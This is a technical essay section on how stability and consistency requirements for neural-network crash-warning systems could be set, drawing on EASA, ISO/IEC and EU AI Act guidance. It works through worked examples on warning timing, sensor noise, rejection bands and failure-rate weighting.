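The most detailed guidance comes from aviation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, lists objectives for machine learning in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*. The table shows the objectives closest to the four properties.

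| Objective | What the applicant examines | Nearest property |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | How changes in training data, labels or random starting values affect the learning algorithm | None |
| LM-12 | How input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, affect the trained model | Prediction stability |
| LM-13 | Behaviour in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog, and in adversarial tests | Prediction stability under larger changes |
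| IMP-01, IMP-06 | Differences between the trained model and the version that runs in operation | Prediction consistency |
| SU-01 | The accuracy of a reference model that a cheaper model imitates | None |

LM-11 and LM-12 both use the word "stability" but test different things. Retraining CRASH with a new random seed and comparing the two networks would address LM-11. Adding noise to one trained network's input would address LM-12. Ten training runs could produce ten nearly identical networks that are all equally sensitive to noise, so passing the first test is little evidence of passing the second.

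SU-01 applies to models that imitate a slower simulation, usually one based on physics. SECURE has no counterpart to it. The definition requires closeness to CRASH regardless of how accurate CRASH is.

These objectives contain no numerical limit for stability and no limit on internal features. The applicant chooses the metrics and the acceptable levels. The perturbations should represent the system's operating conditions, and the stability checks must cover the full range of those conditions, including rare and extreme cases. For LM-13, EASA considers formal methods promising but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations.

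Issue 02 dates from March 2024 and is guidance, not law. EASA published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* in June 2026, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft specifications closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also plans a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. Comments on Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, closed on 12 August, according to EASA's announcement (2026).

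In the 2023 standard 24029-2, which covers all uses of neural networks, ISO/IEC phrase a stability requirement as a question, "is the variation under this threshold?", but do not set the threshold. They define stability only for the network's output. They define sensitivity separately, for changes that carry information. A manufacturer could use sensitivity to require that the accident probability rise when a pedestrian steps into the road, which a stability limit alone would discourage.

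Road vehicles long lacked a standard of this kind. In 2021, Tambon and colleagues found that no certification method existed for machine-learning software. ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, but a network can miss a crash without malfunctioning. ISO/PAS 21448 covers that case but sets no strict robustness criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024 and addresses AI errors that lead to unsafe vehicle behaviour. ISO's public description of it mentions neither a numerical stability limit nor latent representations.

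Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Here "consistently" refers to performance over time, not closeness to a reference model. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not mention latent representations. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find in *Lost in Vagueness* that the article gives providers little concrete direction because the Act leaves technical guidance to harmonised standards.

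Under the original Act, Article 15 would apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Act affects cars and aircraft indirectly, because the EU has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes safety rules for these sectors. EASA describes its draft specifications as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The article would probably apply to a warning system built into a new car in the same way, through future vehicle rules.

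### From a late warning to a permitted change

Suppose the hazard is a warning that comes too late for the driver to stop. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop. At constant speed the car covers that distance in 2.5 seconds, so the warning must come at least 2.5 seconds before impact. If it comes 3.0 seconds before impact on clean video, noise must not delay it by more than half a second, or ten frames at 20 frames per second.

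Suppose the clean probability passes the threshold of 0.5 at the start of those ten frames and peaks at 0.62. If noise lowers the probability by less than 0.12, the peak frame stays above the threshold and the alarm still sounds in time.

Another clip may peak at only 0.53 in its ten frames, which leaves room for a drop of less than 0.03. If the requirement had to protect every clip, the least favourable one would set the limit for all. A more practical requirement might protect 95% of the clips and list the others as known weaknesses. A stability limit cannot help with clips where the alarm comes too late even on clean input.

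Harmless clips limit how much the predicted probability may rise. If the highest probability in a harmless clip is 0.45, noise may raise it by at most 0.05 without causing a false alarm. The limits for rises and falls need not be equal, because a missed crash is worse than a false alarm. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) gives a stability requirement for aviation in this form, with separate lower and upper bounds for each output. The network meets the requirement if every output stays within its bounds for all inputs in the permitted range. In that example, each input can vary by 5% of its value. A percentage suits some sensor readings, but it would allow no change in a black pixel with the value zero.

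The consistency limit, γ₁, takes up part of the same allowance. Suppose a manufacturer has tested one version of the network on the road but installs a compressed version that fits the car's chip. Compression and noise can both delay the alarm. Of the 0.12 in our example, the manufacturer could reserve 0.04 for compression and leave just under 0.08 for noise. Setting γ₁ this way lets the manufacturer rely on test results from the earlier version.

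### Choosing perturbations from the sensor

An engineer can measure a camera's noise by filming a still scene and recording how much each colour value varies from frame to frame. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 brightness levels out of 255. If colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the Euclidean norm of the noise in a 1280 by 720 frame with three colour values per pixel is about 13. The distant pedestrian in an earlier example changed the frame by about 12, so a requirement with a Euclidean radius of 13 would force the network to ignore the pedestrian as well as the noise.

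The maximum norm has a different drawback. The largest deviation among a frame's 2.8 million colour values is typically about five standard deviations, or 10 levels. A radius of 10/255 covers such a frame, but it also covers frames in which every value moves by 10 levels in the most harmful direction. Sensor noise practically never produces frames like these, and training for such a large radius would probably reduce clean accuracy by several points.

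For random noise, a probabilistic requirement is therefore more suitable than a worst-case one. The requirement could be that the accident probability falls by less than 0.08 in at least 99.99% of noisy copies, which an engineer can check by sampling.

A near-complete search is feasible for disturbances with only one or two adjustable quantities. Testing brightness from 70% to 130% in steps of one percentage point takes 61 runs per clip. In a similar example from ISO/IEC, a picture of a car must keep its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

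In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) proposed a metric for driving systems that applies several kinds of changes to each image, including rotations and attacks, and records the largest drop in the network's output. In one image, an attack lowered the probability of "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, a drop of 0.22. The metric averages these drops over all images, so a safety requirement would also need a limit on the drop for any single image.

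SECURE perturbs features, so an engineer would also have to pass noisy frames through VGG-16 and measure how far the features move. Wang and colleagues do not relate their radius of 0.01 or the noise levels in their tests to any camera.

### The rejection band

Suppose noise can move the probability by at most 0.1, and the decision threshold is 0.5. Noise then can't reverse a decision if the clean probability is above 0.6 or below 0.4. A system that acts only on such outputs and abstains on the rest has a rejection band from 0.4 to 0.6.

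In the car, however, the system has only the noisy output. If it applies the same band to that output, an observed probability of 0.63 means that the clean one is at least 0.53, so the alarm matches the prediction for clean video. An observed 0.57 could come from a clean 0.47, so the system abstains. Noise can still turn an alarm into an abstention, for example by lowering 0.65 to 0.55, but not into an all-clear, which would require an observed probability below 0.4. The system is certain to act despite the noise only if the clean probability is more than 0.2 from the threshold.

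The system then abstains more often. If 7% of frames have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, it abstains on all of those frames. A more stable network, whose output moves by at most 0.05, needs a band only half as wide. If 3% of frames fall into this narrower band, the system abstains less than half as often.

A driver warning system cannot abstain neutrally, because the driver takes silence to mean there is no danger. If the system stays silent within the band, it behaves as if the threshold were 0.6. In the braking example, the clean probability peaked at 0.62 before the deadline, and noise of 0.1 could lower that to 0.52. The system would then stay silent and warn too late, even though 0.1 is within the limit of 0.12 derived above. The delay calculation therefore has to include the band.

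A separate signal, such as an amber light, could show the driver that the prediction is uncertain. Alternatively, the alarm could switch on above 0.6, switch off below 0.4, and keep its last state in between. Then, if the clean probability stays constant, noise of up to 0.1 can't switch the alarm on and off repeatedly.

Classifiers with a reject option abstain when the right answer is in doubt, whereas the stability band deals only with noise. Under a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a smaller penalty c. The classifier abstains when its highest class probability is below 1 − c. With two classes and a penalty of 0.4, it abstains between 0.4 and 0.6, the same range as in our example. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, and neither it nor the stability band catches a wrong answer given with high confidence.

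Comparing classifiers that can abstain requires both the error rate among the answers given and the share of inputs that get an answer, because a classifier that abstains on almost everything can easily have a low error rate.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Sensor noise may reverse an alarm far more often in rain than in sunshine. The overall failure rate therefore depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

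In their 2021 paper on the reliability of classifiers, Zhao and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells. They multiply the misclassification rate in each cell by the share of inputs that fall into it, then add up the results. They count errors against the true label, because a robust prediction can still be wrong.

The table applies the same sum to three driving conditions, with invented figures. A failure is a wrong alarm decision in one frame.

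| Conditions | Share of frames | Failures per million frames | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 70% | 10 | 7 |
| Dry, night | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Rain | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| All | 100% | | 127 |

Rain makes up a tenth of the driving but causes almost four fifths of the failures. Halving the failure rate in rain would lower the total from 127 to 77 failures per million frames, while removing every failure in dry daylight would lower it only to 120. In a wetter region, with 30% rain and 50% dry daylight, the same network would have 325.

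The shares and failure rates are estimates, so the total is uncertain too. For a cell with share Q and failure rate λ, Zhao and colleagues compute the variance of the product as

V[Qλ] = E[λ]² V[Q] + E[Q]² V[λ] + V[Q] V[λ]

where E is the estimated mean and V the variance. They add up these variances to get an upper limit for the total. If the total of 127 has a standard deviation of 30, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 127 + 1.64 × 30, or about 176. The formula treats all the estimates as independent, which cannot be quite right for the shares, since they have to add up to 100%.

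Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, which they divide into 250 by 250 cells. The cells are narrower than the smallest observed distance between two classes, so each should contain only one true label. If a cell contains two, they set its failure rate to 1, the worst case. Cells without data are a bigger problem because their label comes from a vote among the network's own predictions, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell would appear correct.

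The number of cells also grows too fast for video. With 250 intervals per dimension, ten dimensions would give about 10²⁴ cells, and a video frame has millions of dimensions. A manufacturer would instead have to use broad conditions like those in the table and collect labelled clips for each.

Two further assumptions don't fit accident warnings well. The first is that the data follow the operational profile. Accident clips make up 35% of DAD but a tiny share of real driving, where nearly all failures would be false alarms. A plain failure rate would hardly reflect missed crashes, so the sum needs weights for severity as well. Cheng and colleagues suggest a scale that gives the highest penalty to mistaking a pedestrian for background and one of the lowest to the opposite error.

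The second assumption is that successive inputs are independent. At 72,000 frames per hour, 127 failures per million frames average about nine per hour, but a dirty lens could cause hundreds in a row, followed by none for the rest of the week. Counting late warnings and false alarms per 1,000 hours of driving would be more meaningful than counting failed frames.

### Should a requirement cover the latent representation?

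One argument against a latent limit is that only the output reaches the driver, so noise that changes the hidden state but never changes an alarm harms nobody. Such a limit can also reject a safe network or pass an unsafe one, as earlier examples showed.

Requiring latent consistency would also limit a manufacturer to one architecture. If the reference model has 512 features and its successor has 256, the distance between their latent representations is undefined. The requirement could therefore prevent the manufacturer from using a better network in its vehicles.

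The best reason for a latent limit is that drives last much longer than DAD's five-second test clips. If a car ran a recurrent network continuously, a disturbance might leave the alarm unchanged for five seconds and cause an error in the sixth. Longer recordings would reveal some of these delayed errors, but measuring the hidden state could reveal the problem as soon as it arises.

Latent measurements also help engineers diagnose failures. If water on the lens stops the classifier from raising an alarm, the output shows only that the classifier failed. Comparing each layer's features with and without the water shows whether the image encoder let the disturbance through or the recurrent layers amplified it, so engineers know which part to retrain.

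Early warning during a drive is harder, because latent stability compares a noisy frame with a clean copy that the car doesn't have. The car could add a little extra noise and measure how far the features move, but this requires running the network twice per frame. Robust training may also weaken the signal, as *Beyond False Stability* found for attacked images. The car could check latent consistency live by running the reference model alongside the classifier, but this would also roughly double the computation.

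Cheng and colleagues propose an internal check that needs no clean copy. It counts how many units in a layer are active and compares inputs from the same kind of scene. Suppose a layer has 256 units and most rainy scenes activate between 96 and 128 of them. If the counts are grouped into ranges of 32, the metric also accepts the neighbouring ranges, so a rainy scene is unusual if it activates fewer than 64 units or more than 160. The check takes little compute, but two scenes can activate the same number of units without sharing any active units.

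A requirement can also apply to intermediate results that people can read. In the Tempe crash, the system discarded its history of the woman's movement each time it changed her label. An engineer could require the system to keep this history when the label changes, and could justify that requirement from the hazard. Justifying a particular limit on 512 unlabelled numbers this way is much harder.

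On present evidence, limits on the output make better requirements than limits on latent distances, which are more useful for deciding what to investigate. For example, engineers might examine every clip in which noise shifts the latent representation by more than half the latent tolerance. SECURE's ablation and ARREST suggest that latent penalties are useful in training, but this doesn't mean the finished product has to meet a latent requirement.

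Tests on long recordings could show whether a limit on latent shifts deserves more weight. Engineers would add noise to one frame, measure how far the output and the hidden state move, and count the alarm errors in the following minute. If large latent shifts led to more errors than small ones, even when the immediate change in output was the same, the latent measurement would predict alarm errors that an output limit would miss.
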